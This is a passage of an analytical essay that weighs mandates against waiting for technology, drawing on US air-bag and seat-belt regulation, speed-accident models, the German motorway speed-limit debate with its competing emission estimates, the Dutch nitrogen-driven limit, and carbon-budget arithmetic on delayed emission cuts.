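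Insurance companies fought the decision with a cost-benefit study by William Nordhaus, the economist whose climate model Lomborg later relied on. Nordhaus calculated that a one-year delay would cost about five times what it saved, and that dropping the rule would leave the country some $4.5 billion worse off. According to Albaum, Nordhaus and NHTSA differed mainly over how many people would use automatic belts. Nordhaus assumed 60%, while NHTSA thought the figure could be anywhere from 15 to 60%. Another economist, Henry Grabowski, found large benefits from automatic belts but almost none from air bags, because air bags cost so much. Cost-benefit analysis, which Lomborg recommends, could therefore support a rule that the industry called premature, though the result depended on a guess about whether drivers would use the belts.

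The Supreme Court decided in 1983 that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. All nine justices agreed that it should have considered requiring air bags alone. White reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency could stop accepting them. Five justices also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because a driver who reattached one would be protected on every later trip, even if they forgot about it. Justice William Rehnquist and three others disagreed about the belts. He added that a new administration may reasonably give more weight to cost and public resistance than the last one did. The Court told the agency to reconsider and explain its decision, but did not order that air bags be installed.

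In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole required carmakers to put automatic protection in 10% of new cars from September 1986 and in all of them from September 1989, with extra credit for air bags. But the requirement would lapse if states containing two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws that met federal conditions. Carmakers promptly paid for a national campaign for belt laws. Air-bag supporters also lobbied for belt laws, but for versions that failed to meet at least one of the conditions, so the requirement survived.

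Customers then changed their minds about air bags. In March 1990, two Chryslers with air bags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away. Chrysler advertised the crash heavily. In December 1991, Congress passed a law requiring air bags for both front seats. By the 1994 model year, 91% of passenger car models had air bags, ahead of the legal deadline. The law covered all new cars and light trucks by September 1998, 29 years after the first proposal.

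### Was the air bag ready?

By January 2004 air bags had saved almost 14,000 people in the United States and killed 133, including 41 children, according to NHTSA figures that Albaum reports. Until about 1997, passenger air bags probably killed more children under 13 than they saved. In 1997, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* changed the agency's tests so that carmakers could quickly make the bags inflate less forcefully.

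So the carmakers' warning of 1969 was correct. Waiting did not remove the danger, though, because they still had no technical solution when they began selling passenger air bags in large numbers two decades later. The federal rule increased the danger because its tests required the bags to protect unbelted adults, which takes a more violent inflation than protecting belted ones. An earlier mandate would probably have saved many adults, but it might also have killed more children, since fewer of them rode belted in the back seat in the 1970s.

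The regulators also overestimated the benefit of air bags alone. In 1984 they expected a 20 to 40% reduction in front-seat deaths, but the measured reduction for drivers was 14%. Air bags and seat belts together cut driver deaths by 51%, which was within the range the regulators had predicted.

Two economists, Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston, argued in 1995 that air bags had spread because buyers wanted them, and that this success cast doubt on the value of safety regulation. There is some support for their argument in Europe, where no rule required air bags, yet by 1995 observers expected 40 to 50% of new cars to have one for the driver. Side air bags also spread through the American market from 1995 without a mandate.

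Albaum replies that European buyers became interested only after reading about American crashes, and that air bags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government support. General Motors had tried to sell them in the 1970s and Mercedes-Benz had tried in Europe, both with little success. He seems right about the frontal air bag. The side air bag better supports Mannering and Winston's argument, although by then carmakers knew how to build air bags and customers already wanted them.

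### Seat belts before and after the law

An air bag works without any action by the driver, but a seat belt or motorcycle helmet protects only someone who wears it. Getting people to wear belts and helmets took more work than inventing them, since millions of cars already had belts that people didn't use.

In Britain, years of publicity had persuaded no more than about 40% of people to wear seat belts before front-seat belts became compulsory on 31 January 1983. That December, the transport minister Lynda Chalker told Parliament that about 94% of people were complying (Hansard, 1983). In the first five months of the law, deaths and serious injuries among people in the front seats of cars and light vans were 20% lower than in the same months of 1982. Five months is a short period, and Chalker said a full assessment would take another year, but belt use more than doubled almost at once.

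The American increase was slower. Observers in 19 cities found 14% of drivers wearing belts in 1984, when New York passed its law. The share rose to 42% in 1987 and 51% in 1991. Albaum warns that nobody has separated the effect of the state laws from that of the automatic belts carmakers were fitting in the same years. Enforcement also seems to matter. In 2003 belt use was 79% nationally but over 90% in California and Washington state, where police enforced the law well. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports that 91.3% of adults in front seats wore belts nationally.

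Seat-belt laws place very little burden on drivers, which helps to explain why people came to accept them. A climate rule with so small a burden would hardly need defending. The comparison is most useful for technology that already exists but goes unused, such as insulation or heat pumps, because more research does nothing to get it installed.

### Safer cars on the same roads

The best evidence for Lomborg's position comes from the years after the seat belt law. Deaths in vehicles in the UK fell 60%, from 2,245 in 1983 to 888 in 2012, according to *Vehicle deaths at an all-time low 30 years after seat belt law*, a press release from the motoring organisation RAC. Air bags, anti-lock brakes and side-impact protection spread during those years, while the motorway limit stayed at 70 mph. The belt law can't explain much of this decline, because it was already in force for eleven months of 1983.

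It is harder to say how much of the fall in road deaths came from better cars, because roads, emergency medicine and attitudes to drunk driving also improved, and regulators required some of the car improvements. Still, a country clearly can make its roads much safer without slowing everyone down.

There is also a reasonable argument against writing detailed rules early. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) explains that US regulators took from 1991 to 2010 to issue a safety standard for electric vehicles. At that pace, a standard for self-driving software could be out of date long before it was finished. Old standards can also keep out new products. Cars with cameras instead of side mirrors had been on sale in Europe since 2016 but were still unavailable in the United States in 2022, because the US standard was written for mirrors.

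Air bags' problems with unbelted adults and small children support this argument. But the centre still wants carmakers to be regulated while the technology matures. It relies on an existing legal duty to recall any vehicle with an unsafe defect. That duty is also a binding rule, and it covers technologies not yet invented.

### What happens when traffic slows down

Lomborg wrote that slightly lower limits in Western Europe would save 10,000 lives a year. Research on speed makes it easy to believe that small changes have large effects. The standard tool is the power model, from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson's 2004 thesis *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*. It predicts fatal accidents from the average speed of traffic:

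fatal accidents after = fatal accidents before × (new average speed / old average speed)⁴

If average speed falls from 100 to 95 km/h, the ratio of new to old speed is 0.95. Raised to the fourth power, that is about 0.81, so fatal accidents fall by about 19%. For all accidents with injuries, the exponent is 2, which gives a fall of about 10%. Fatal accidents fall more because a smaller share of injury accidents are fatal at lower speeds.

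Later research kept the general relationship but revised the numbers. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) combined 526 estimates from 115 studies and produced separate versions of the model for urban and rural roads. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) used only studies with data from after 2000 and estimated exponents of 5.5 for the number of people killed and 3.9 for injury accidents. With those values, the same 5% cut in speed means about 25% fewer deaths and 18% fewer injury accidents.

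The power model predicts the same percentage reduction in deaths when traffic slows from 30 to 20 km/h as when it slows from 90 to 60, because both are cuts of a third. This is odd, so Elvik has also tested an exponential model, in which the effect depends on the absolute change in speed. This model multiplies the earlier number of deaths by *e* to the power of 0.08 times the change in km/h. A drop of 5 km/h therefore multiplies deaths by *e* to the power of −0.4, a reduction of about 33%. Both models fit the data very well, so the shape of the curve remains uncertain, but deaths clearly fall when traffic slows.

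The review includes several places that changed their speed limits. The table shows what happened to average speed, deaths and injury accidents in some of them.

| Place | Speed limit, km/h | Average speed, km/h | Deaths | Injury accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 741 km of road | 80 to 70 | 75.3 to 71.2 | 29% fewer | 18% fewer |
| Norway, 393 km of road | 90 to 80 | 85.1 to 82.2 | 22% fewer | 12% fewer |
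| South Australia, 1,060 km of road | 110 to 100 | 99.4 to 97.5 | 16% fewer | 21% fewer |
| South Australia, urban default limit | 60 to 50 | 55.8 to 52.0 | 37% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Canada, 181 km of residential streets | 50 to 40 | 50.5 to 47.2 | no figure | 50% fewer |
| Hungary, nationwide increase | 80 to 90 | 78.0 to 80.1 | 13% more | no figure |

Cutting the limit by 10 km/h lowered average speed by only 2 to 4 km/h, because many drivers were already below the old limit and others ignored the new one. Using the change in the limit in the power model, instead of the change in average speed, would therefore greatly overestimate the fall in deaths.

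South Australia's urban limit is a good check on the model. With the newer exponents, the model predicts that the fall in average speed from 55.8 to 52.0 km/h would cut deaths by about 32% and injury accidents by about 24%, which is close to what happened. The Canadian drop in injury accidents looks larger than the change in speed would explain. The model predicts a drop of about 23%, so either something else also improved or chance inflated the figure.

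Accidents can increase on individual roads even when traffic slows. On one 4.8 km stretch in the United States, average speed fell by 6 km/h but injury accidents rose by 45%. Elvik and colleagues had only 18 estimates for deaths, and a cluster of very high estimates may mean that hard-to-explain results, such as more deaths after traffic slows, tend to go unpublished. Removing the most suspicious estimates barely changed the average. The researchers consider changes in speed limits better evidence of the effect of speed than police campaigns, because officers who stop speeding drivers also catch drunk drivers and people without seat belts.

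None of these figures includes the time that drivers lose. At the average speeds in South Australia's towns, a 10 km drive took about 47 seconds longer after the change. That is trivial for one person, but a million people making that drive every day would lose about 13,000 hours a day in total, which should be counted alongside the lives saved. At 5 mph, the same drive would take an hour and a quarter.

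### Speed limits and newer cars

Elvik and colleagues found that the link between speed and accidents was at least as strong in newer studies as in older ones, even though cars had better safety technology. Cars with electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, accounted for 1% of the distance driven in Norway in 1996 and 86% in 2018. Emergency brake assistance spread almost as fast. The researchers suggest that an older car might have crashed at either 50 or 55 km/h, while a modern one can stop or swerve in time at 50 but not at 55, though they have only a few data points for this explanation. If they are right, safety technology makes a moderate speed limit more valuable.

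EU law required all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance by 2024, as the transport researcher David Zipper explained in *Six Arguments Against ‘Speed Limiting’ Technology*, a 2022 Streetsblog USA interview. The technology works out the local speed limit, for instance from a digital map and the car's position, and helps the driver stay within it. Drivers can briefly override the systems Zipper describes, for example to pass a slow vehicle.

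Zipper advocates the technology and gave no measurements of how many crashes it prevents. He argues that one car keeping to the limit on a narrow city street also slows the cars behind it, so the benefit starts before everyone has the device. He also supports redesigning streets, but points out that this costs billions and takes many years. The EU's mandate can put the equipment into every new car much sooner than buyer demand would. Someone still has to set the limit, because the system has no legal maximum to apply on a road without one.

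## The German motorway speed limit: future technology as an argument against an actual limit

Germany is the only country in Europe with no speed limit on large parts of its motorway network (Clean Energy Wire, *Autobahn speed limit debate flares up again as Germany enters election campaign*). Supporters of a general limit usually propose 120 or 130 km/h (about 75 or 81 mph). Lomborg takes such limits for granted on the roads, but opponents of the German limit argue much as he does about emission cuts. They say that electric cars, digital traffic control and cleaner fuels will work better.

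According to DW's *Germany's Autobahn* (2024), about 30% of Germany's motorways have speed limits. On the rest, the government recommends a top speed of 130 km/h, but drivers may go as fast as they like. Friedrich, Bawidamann and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Modellierung der Umweltwirkung von Tempolimit-Maßnahmen auf Autobahnen und außerorts* that about a fifth of all car travel in Germany takes place on motorways without a limit.

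Germany briefly had a motorway limit of 100 km/h during the 1973 oil crisis, and ADAC, its big motoring club, protested. Every later attempt to introduce a general limit has failed. The pro-business FDP kept one out of its 2021 coalition agreement with the Social Democrats and the Greens. The Social Democrats campaigned for a limit of 130 km/h in the February 2025 election, but they now govern with the conservative CDU/CSU, which opposes a limit.

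### How the Environment Agency reached 6.7 million tonnes

The best-known estimate of the climate benefit comes from the Federal Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), whose *Umweltwirkung eines Tempolimits auf Autobahnen und Außerortsstraßen* (2023) puts the saving from a 120 km/h limit at 6.7 million tonnes of greenhouse gas a year, or 4.2% of German road traffic emissions in 2018. The agency's previous estimate, from 2020, was 2.6 million tonnes.

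The researchers used satellite-navigation data from 2018, which recorded how fast cars drove on about 100,000 short sections of motorway at each hour of the day. They sorted the traffic by speed into free-flowing, dense, saturated and stop-and-go. They then took the emissions per kilometre for each kind of traffic, with and without a limit, from a standard European handbook. They used a traffic model for the number of vehicles and to predict how drivers would react to a limit.

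They calculated the saving in three steps:

1. Vehicles drive more slowly on the same roads, which saves 4.5 million tonnes.
2. The motorway loses some of its time advantage, so some drivers choose shorter routes on other roads. This saves another 1.3 million.
3. Some people leave the car at home and take the train, which saves 0.9 million.

Two of the researchers set out the arithmetic of the first step for cars, Friedrich and Schmaus (2023), in *Umweltwirkung eines Tempolimits auf Autobahnen und Außerortsstraßen*. About 65.2% of car travel on motorways takes place where there is no limit. Of that, 29% is in free-flowing traffic, 37% in dense traffic and 32% in saturated traffic. A 120 km/h limit would cut emissions per kilometre by 21.2%, 19.4% and 6.2% respectively:

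0.652 × (0.29 × 21.2% + 0.37 × 19.4% + 0.32 × 6.2%) ≈ 10.0%

Stretches that already have a 130 km/h limit add another 0.7 points, so car emissions on motorways would fall by between 10 and 11%. A limit helps even in saturated traffic, where the average speed is already below 120 km/h, because some drivers still accelerate hard whenever a gap opens and then brake again. This burns fuel and disturbs everyone behind them.

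The first step is the most reliable. The other two depend on a model of how people choose routes and means of transport, and nobody has been able to test that model against a national speed limit in Germany.

### The FDP's rival study

The FDP's parliamentary group commissioned two economists to examine the estimate. Eisenkopf and Knorr (2023), in *Tempolimit auf Autobahnen*, concluded that slower cars would save at most 1.1 million tonnes a year, against about 4.2 million in the agency's figures for the same effect. They multiplied three numbers:

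- 55% of motorway travel takes place on stretches without a limit;
- 38% of travel on those stretches is faster than 130 km/h;
- a 120 km/h limit reduces emissions per kilometre by 13.3%.

The product is 2.78%, and 2.78% of the roughly 40 million tonnes that cars emit on motorways is 1.1 million.

Friedrich and Schmaus found several errors in this calculation. The 13.3% comes from emission figures that include heavy lorries, which can't drive at 130 km/h, and the right figure for cars in free-flowing traffic is about 21%. The calculation leaves out the 15% of travel between 120 and 130 km/h. It also allows for roadworks twice, since they had already lowered the measured speeds. Eisenkopf and Knorr had also tried two higher inputs, with two-thirds of travel on unlimited stretches and a 20% reduction per kilometre, which raised their result to 5.06%, or about 2 million tonnes. The headline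 figure was therefore very sensitive to inputs that they had got wrong or set low.

Some of the economists' criticisms were right, though. They complained that outsiders couldn't reproduce the agency's traffic model, which belongs to a private company, and Friedrich and Schmaus agreed. The economists also objected that the agency had predicted how many drivers would switch to trains without looking at which trains were available. When Friedrich and colleagues added public transport to the model a year later, the total saving at 120 km/h fell from 6.7 to 6.2 million tonnes.

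The Federal Highway Research Institute published its own estimate in March 2025. ADAC reports that the institute expects a 130 km/h limit to save 1.3 to 2.0 million tonnes a year, depending on how many drivers obey it. The institute did not count changes of route or switches to the train.

| Estimate | Limit, km/h | Effects counted | Saving, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment Agency, 2020 | 120 | slower driving | 2.6 |
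| Umweltbundesamt, 2023 | 120 | slower driving | 4.5 |
| Umweltbundesamt, 2023 | 120 | slower driving, new routes, fewer car trips | 6.7 |
| Eisenkopf and Knorr, 2023 | 120 | slower driving, cars only | at most 1.1 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, 2024 | 120 | slower driving, new routes, fewer car trips | 6.2 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, 2024 | 130 | slower driving, new routes, fewer car trips | 3.5 |
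| Friedrich and colleagues, 2024 | 130 | slower driving | 2.5 |
| Highway Research Institute, 2025 | 130 | slower driving | 1.3 to 2.0 |

In much of the public dispute, people compare figures for different limits and different effects. The two most recent studies give fairly close figures for the same limit and the same effect, at 1.3 to 2.0 million tonnes and 2.5 million. A 130 km/h limit would probably save around 2 million tonnes a year from slower driving alone, and a 120 km/h limit considerably more.

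### The carmakers' case

The carmakers' association, VDA, argues that advances in technology will make the limit obsolete. In *Speed limit has hardly any noticeable climate effect*, it accepts that a limit would have some effect, but complains that the agency "completely ignores" the spread of electric cars. It cites the government's plan at the time for 15 million electric cars by 2030, about a third of all cars in Germany. It wants electronic signs that can show a limit where and when one is necessary, and it expects driver assistance systems to make motorways safer still. It also quotes Volker Wissing, the FDP transport minister at the time, who called for better conditions for electric cars and carbon-neutral fuels.

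The VDA was right that the 2023 estimate described the cars of 2018. But the 15 million was a government target, and Germany is far from meeting it. The country began 2026 with about two million battery-electric cars and would need to add 2.6 million a year to reach 15 million by the end of 2030. Germans buy fewer than three million new cars a year, and only about one in five of those bought in 2025 was fully electric.

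Digital traffic control is a weaker alternative to a general speed limit. When an electronic sign shows 100 km/h, that limit is legally binding and drivers who ignore it can be fined, so the signs are a more flexible form of the same rule. This flexibility is useful in fog or heavy traffic. But the signs would normally show no limit on a clear, empty road, where a limit saves the most fuel per kilometre.

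The VDA also credits driver assistance with much of the two-thirds fall in motorway deaths between 2000 and 2020. That may be right, but it doesn't show how many more lives a speed limit would save. A car also uses less fuel at 120 km/h than at 160, whether it runs on petrol or on the carbon-neutral fuels that also featured in Germany's dispute over EU rules on new combustion cars.

### How the saving shrinks as cars go electric

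Friedrich and colleagues answered the objection about electric cars with a simple formula for the yearly saving from cars:

saving = *L* × (1 − *a*) × *e* × *f*

Here *L* is the total distance that cars travel, *a* is the share of that distance driven by battery-electric cars, and *e* is the carbon dioxide that other cars emit per kilometre. The last term, *f*, is the percentage by which the limit reduces car emissions. At 120 km/h it is 5.5%, which includes the effect of drivers changing route or switching to the train.

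In 2018 cars travelled 642.3 billion kilometres and emitted about 167 grams per kilometre. If every car burned fuel, the limit would save 5.5% of these emissions, or about 5.9 million tonnes a year (642.3 billion × 167 grams × 5.5%). The table changes only the electric share.

| Share of car travel by electric cars | Saving from cars at 120 km/h, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| 14% | 5.1 |
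| 34% | 3.9 |
| 60% | 2.4 |
| 100% | 0 |

Government projections from 2024 give average shares of 14% for 2025 to 2030 and 34% for 2031 to 2035. Even if Germany had been on course to have the 15 million electric cars, and they were driven as far as other cars, the speed limit would still have cut emissions by about 3.9 million tonnes in 2030.

Friedrich and colleagues also did the full calculation, which included lorries and vans and accounted for the lower traffic and emissions in the same projections. They found that a 120 km/h limit would save 28 million tonnes from 2025 to 2030, or about 4.7 million a year, and another 16 million from 2031 to 2035, or 3.2 million a year. Without the limit, Germany will have missed roughly 9 million of those 44 million tonnes in savings by the end of 2026.

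VDA is right that the limit will matter less as cars improve, but that is a reason to introduce it early, when it saves the most emissions. The limit also insures against electric cars spreading more slowly than the government expects, in which case it would save more than 44 million tonnes. If they spread so fast that the limit no longer helps the climate, a later government can repeal it.

A limit would also reduce the electricity that electric cars use. If a third of travel is electric and cars use the study's figure of 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, the same 5.5% reduction would save about 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That would also reduce emissions, as long as some power stations burn coal or gas.

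Electric cars will still do much more for the climate than any speed limit. Dirk Messner, the head of the Environment Agency, said that saving 6.7 million tonnes without a speed limit would take three million extra electric cars, and that the subsidies for them would have cost the state more than €13 billion. At that rate, 15 million electric cars would save over 30 million tonnes a year. But Germany doesn't have to choose between the two, because a speed limit doesn't slow down battery research or make electric cars more expensive.

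### Catalytic converters instead of a limit in 1985

West Germany had a similar argument in the 1980s about a different pollutant. Scientists and newspapers warned of *Waldsterben* (forest dieback) caused by acid rain. Because nitrogen oxides from car exhausts contributed to the acid rain, campaigners called for a motorway limit of 100 km/h. In 1985 Germany's technical inspection associations, the TÜV, ran a large trial of that limit on selected stretches of motorway. Many drivers ignored it, and measured nitrogen oxides fell only slightly. That November, Helmut Kohl's government decided against a general limit and relied on the catalytic converter instead.

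For nitrogen oxides, the converter turned out to be a good substitute for a speed limit. A working three-way converter removes around 90% of them from a petrol engine's exhaust, far more than any realistic speed limit could have. The forests didn't die on the scale people had feared, though much of this was due to a 1983 regulation that forced power plants to remove sulphur from their smoke.

The episode gives less support to people who want to wait for future inventions. American cars had used catalytic converters since the mid-1970s, so the German government was choosing a device that already worked. The government also had to promote unleaded petrol and offer tax breaks for cleaner cars, and from 1993 European law in effect required a converter in every new petrol car. Cars without one stayed on the roads for years. An enforced speed limit would have reduced their emissions immediately,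 so the two measures could have worked together during the changeover.

A catalytic converter also does not reduce carbon dioxide, which an engine inevitably produces when it burns petrol. The 1985 decision solved most of the problem it was meant to address, but it left Germany without a speed limit that would later have helped to reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

### Small effects, lost time and freedom

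The technology argument is only one of several, and probably not the most important. Grünwald and Patterson (2025), in *Roadblocks of polarization*, studied how opposition to the German limit arose, using newspapers, internet forums, parliamentary debates and party programmes. They reconstructed the reasoning that led people to reject the policy, and found three kinds:

- People distrusted the motives behind the proposal.
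- They were defending values such as personal freedom.
- They felt that politicians had overlooked their needs, above all their dependence on a car.

Faith in future technology is not one of the three. The study can't show how many people held each view, but it suggests that promises of future technology mostly support a position people already hold for other reasons.

Climate Matters' *What causes political backlash against climate action?* also summarises a finding that politicians and traditional news media relied on abstract and ideological arguments much more often than people in online discussions did. In those discussions, the need for a car to earn a living mattered at least as much. Most drivers would lose only a few minutes on a long journey under a speed limit, but someone who depends on a car may see it as the first of several restrictions.

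Much of the distrust came from the belief that the saving is tiny and the limit merely symbolic. VDA calculates that even 6.7 million tonnes would be less than 0.02% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. That is true, but almost any single measure in one country looks negligible by that standard, including most of the technologies that VDA prefers. It is more useful to compare the saving with Germany's own plans. The Bundestag's research service notes that German climate law set a limit of 85 million tonnes for transport emissions in 2030. Road traffic alone emitted 144 million in 2022. A rule that saved 4.7 million tonnes a year would make a modest but real contribution, closing about 8% of that gap.

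Eisenkopf and Knorr made a more serious objection, that the limit costs too much for what it achieves. Using the agency's own figure for the emissions saved, they put the cost to society at about €390 per tonne, while an EU emissions trading permit for one tonne cost about €80 in 2022. Messner had called the limit practically free, and the difference depends largely on how one values drivers' time.

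A rough calculation for a 130 km/h limit shows that the cost of cutting emissions this way depends heavily on how travel time is valued. Friedrich and colleagues estimate that the average person would spend an extra 1.4 hours a year in cars, or about 116 million hours across the whole population. Slower driving would save 2.5 million tonnes of emissions and therefore about a billion litres of fuel, worth perhaps €0.8 billion before tax. If an hour is worth €7, the fuel savings offset the lost time. At €10 an hour, each tonne avoided costs about €140, and at €20 it costs about €600. None of these figures includes the crashes that a limit would prevent.

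So the limit could be cheap or expensive, and its opponents can reasonably say that it fails the kind of cost-benefit test Lomborg recommends, an objection that does not depend on electric cars.

Eisenkopf and Knorr also proposed a different binding rule, which was to bring road transport into the EU's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits. Under a fixed cap, a speed limit would free up permits for someone else to use, so total emissions would stay the same. This is a good argument once a strict cap exists. The EU adopted a separate trading system for road and heating fuels in 2023, but in late 2026 fuel suppliers still did not have to hand in permits under it.

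### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026 the crash researcher Siegfried Brockmann of the Björn Steiger Stiftung, a foundation that works to improve emergency care, published a new estimate of how many lives a limit would save. According to taz's *Tempolimit* (2026), he expects a 130 km/h limit to prevent 25 to 30% of motorway deaths, or 70 to 90 a year. That is about 3% of all road deaths in Germany, which Brockmann considers a lot for a single measure.

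The power model of speed and crashes gives a slightly lower figure of about 21% fewer deaths, based on the 4.1% fall in average motorway speed that Friedrich and colleagues expect from a 130 km/h limit. Some of that gain could be lost because the limit would push some drivers onto country roads, where VDA says the risk of dying is about three and a half times as high as on a motorway. This change of route adds to the climate saving estimated by the Environment Agency, but it could lead to more deaths on country roads unless the government also lowered the limit there.

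Once every car runs on clean electricity, a speed limit will no longer cut emissions, but it will still save lives, because a crash at 180 km/h is just as deadly in an electric car.

Later that month Steffen Bilger, the new transport minister from the CDU, ruled out a general limit for as long as the present coalition governs, according to *Verkehrsminister lehnt generelles Tempolimit auf Autobahnen ab* (2026). Hesse (2026), in *Tempolimit auf Autobahnen*, sets out the reasons that Bilger and his ministry gave in September:

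- Many people already drive more slowly because of fuel prices or cruise control, so a limit would save little carbon dioxide.
- German motorways are safer than most European motorways that have a limit.
- Many people would feel that a limit restricted their freedom, and it would deepen the country's divisions.
- The government prefers to rely on electric cars, railways, public transport and digitalisation.

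Only the last of these is mainly about technology, and it concerns railways and buses, which already exist. The safety argument is flawed, as Hesse points out, because a comparison with other countries shows how safe the motorways are now but not how much safer a limit would make them.

The evidence on whether drivers are slowing down is mixed. Eisenkopf and Knorr cite counts from North Rhine-Westphalia in which the share of cars going faster than 130 km/h on unlimited stretches fell from 22.4% in summer 2021 to 18.6% in summer 2022, when fuel was expensive. Friedrich and colleagues cite another 2022 analysis that found no noticeable effect of fuel prices on speed. If Bilger is right, a limit would save less carbon dioxide than the older estimates suggest, but it would also inconvenience fewer people, which makes it hard to argue that it would divide the country.

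In November Bilger repeated his refusal on the television programme *Arena*, saying that people overestimate the effect of a limit (Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, *Effekt werde „überschätzt*, 2026). On the same programme he defended a fuel rebate and a price rise for the Deutschlandticket, the national public transport pass (Hauberg, *Einschränkung ihrer Freiheit*, 2026). These policies give drivers less reason to slow down or take the train, so both weaken the alternatives that he and his ministry had offered two months earlier.

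VCD Nordrhein-Westfalen (2026), the regional branch of a transport association that campaigns for a limit, replied that the conservatives were using voluntary slower driving as an argument against a binding rule for everyone and ignoring the will of the majority. Surveys support the claim about the majority. DW reported in 2024 that more than half of Germans wanted a limit, including more than half of ADAC's members, although men, people under 24 and very frequent drivers were more likely to oppose one.

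### Why the Netherlands slowed down

The Dutch government disliked the idea of a lower limit too, but a court ruling left it with few other quick options. EU law protects certain nature reserves from excess nitrogen, which reaches them from farms, traffic and industry. From 2015 a national programme allowed Dutch authorities to approve new farms, roads and housing because the government expected to reduce nitrogen later. On 29 May 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that permits could not rely on those future cuts. It found that the authorities had granted permits without the required certainty that the cuts would bring a benefit.

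The ruling stalled thousands of projects. The government needed a reduction it could count on immediately, so in November 2019 it announced a lower daytime speed limit, which took effect in March 2020. According to EUfactcheck, a European fact-checking project, the limit became 100 km/h from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. and 130 km/h at night. Prime Minister Mark Rutte, whose party had championed the 130 km/h limit, openly disliked the change.

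Most of the nitrogen that reaches Dutch nature reserves comes from sources other than traffic, above all livestock, so the lower speed limit removed only a very small share of it. The Dutch government could still use this reduction to let builders start work on new homes because it was dependable, even though a German minister could have dismissed it as symbolic. A larger reduction that depended on cleaner farming in the future would not have allowed the building to start.

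German climate law puts less pressure on a transport minister. According to DW, a reform of the Climate Action Act allows the government to make up for excess transport emissions elsewhere, for example with more renewable energy. Bilger can therefore count on future sales of electric cars, and construction doesn't have to stop if those sales come later than expected.

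## Is it cheaper to wait for better technology?

German ministers who point to the electric cars of the 2030s are betting that later emission cuts will be cheap enough to make up for having less time to make them. Economists made the case for this kind of bet in the 1990s, and it is a better argument than the one about a 5 mph limit.

### The case for cutting later

The classic statement of the case for waiting is a *Nature* paper by Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*. Governments were then discussing ceilings on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, measured in parts per million (ppm). The IPCC had drawn paths to several ceilings, with emissions soon falling below their expected course. Wigley and his co-authors drew paths to the same ceilings in which emissions rose as expected for some years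 and then fell faster.

*Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints* (Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong, 1998) summarises three reasons why waiting could save money: clean technology will be cheaper in future, owners can keep their equipment until it wears out, and a cost paid later counts for less today.

For a single tonne of carbon dioxide, waiting looks much cheaper. Suppose that avoiding the tonne costs $100 now and that technology lowers the cost by 1% a year. In 20 years it will cost $82, and someone who can earn 5% a year needs to set aside only $31 today to pay for it. If technology lowers the cost by 5% a year, $14 is enough.

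Most of the saving in the slower case comes from the interest rate. With no technical progress, the sum to set aside would be $38, so better technology accounts for only $7 of the $69 saved. The argument for waiting can therefore rest mostly on discounting, even when people present it as an argument about invention.

Each of the three reasons has a weak point. The IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases*, a technical paper from 1997, went through them:

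- **Technology.** The models behind the argument assumed that progress arrives at the same speed whether or not anyone limits emissions. If limits push firms to invent, waiting also delays the inventions.
- **Equipment.** Early scrapping is expensive, but owners who put off cleaner purchases go on buying equipment that they may later have to scrap.
- **Discounting.** A positive discount rate makes even a very rapid change of energy systems look easy if it is far enough away. The people who will have to carry it out may not find it easy.

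The comparison also leaves out the harm done along the way, which can differ between two paths that end at the same ceiling. The IPCC calculated that, until about 2050, the later-cuts path to 550 ppm would bring more warming and sea-level rise than an earlier-cuts path to 750 ppm.

The later path to 550 ppm lets the world emit more carbon in total, but this advantage has faded since 1996. In the IPCC's figures, the world could emit 990 billion tonnes by 2100 on the later path and 870 billion on the earlier one, because oceans and plants have longer to absorb early emissions. Governments now mostly aim to limit temperature rather than concentration. Warming depends on total emissions, so emitting early doesn't allow a similar increase in the total.

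The case for later cuts still includes acting now. Lecocq and colleagues complain that many readers took the 1996 paper as an argument for doing nothing, despite its authors' warnings. The IPCC wrote that a path with later cuts is not a "do nothing" or "wait and see" strategy. It still requires cleaner new equipment, steady spending on research, and every measure that pays for itself, starting at once. Lomborg's package of research and a low, rising carbon tax is fairly close to this. These arguments don't support a minister who rejects a measure and puts nothing in its place.

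### The arithmetic of a fixed budget

A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. Suppose the budget equals 20 years of current emissions, and the world cuts emissions by the same amount each year until they reach zero. Average emissions over the decline are half of today's, so the budget lasts 40 years and each year's cut is 2.5% of current emissions.

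If emissions instead stay flat for ten years, they use up half of the budget. The remaining half allows a straight-line decline of only 20 years, so the yearly cut doubles to 5% and emissions have to reach zero in year 30 rather than year 40.

| Years of delay | Budget left, in years of current emissions | Years from first cut to zero | Yearly cut, as a share of current emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
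| 0 | 20 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 15 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 5% |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 0 | none | impossible |

In a ten-year delay, the last five years increase the yearly emissions cuts needed afterwards far more than the first five. If emissions also grow by 1% a year during the delay, the cuts must be even larger, at about 6.4% of today's emissions each year.

David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, presented a similar calculation at a 2006 US Senate hearing on the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a voluntary technology pact. In *Testimony of David D. Doniger* (2006), he gave the United States an emissions budget of 308 billion tonnes for the century. If the country began cutting emissions in 2010, the pace of cuts would rise gradually to 3.2% a year, but delay would require cuts of 8.2% a year.

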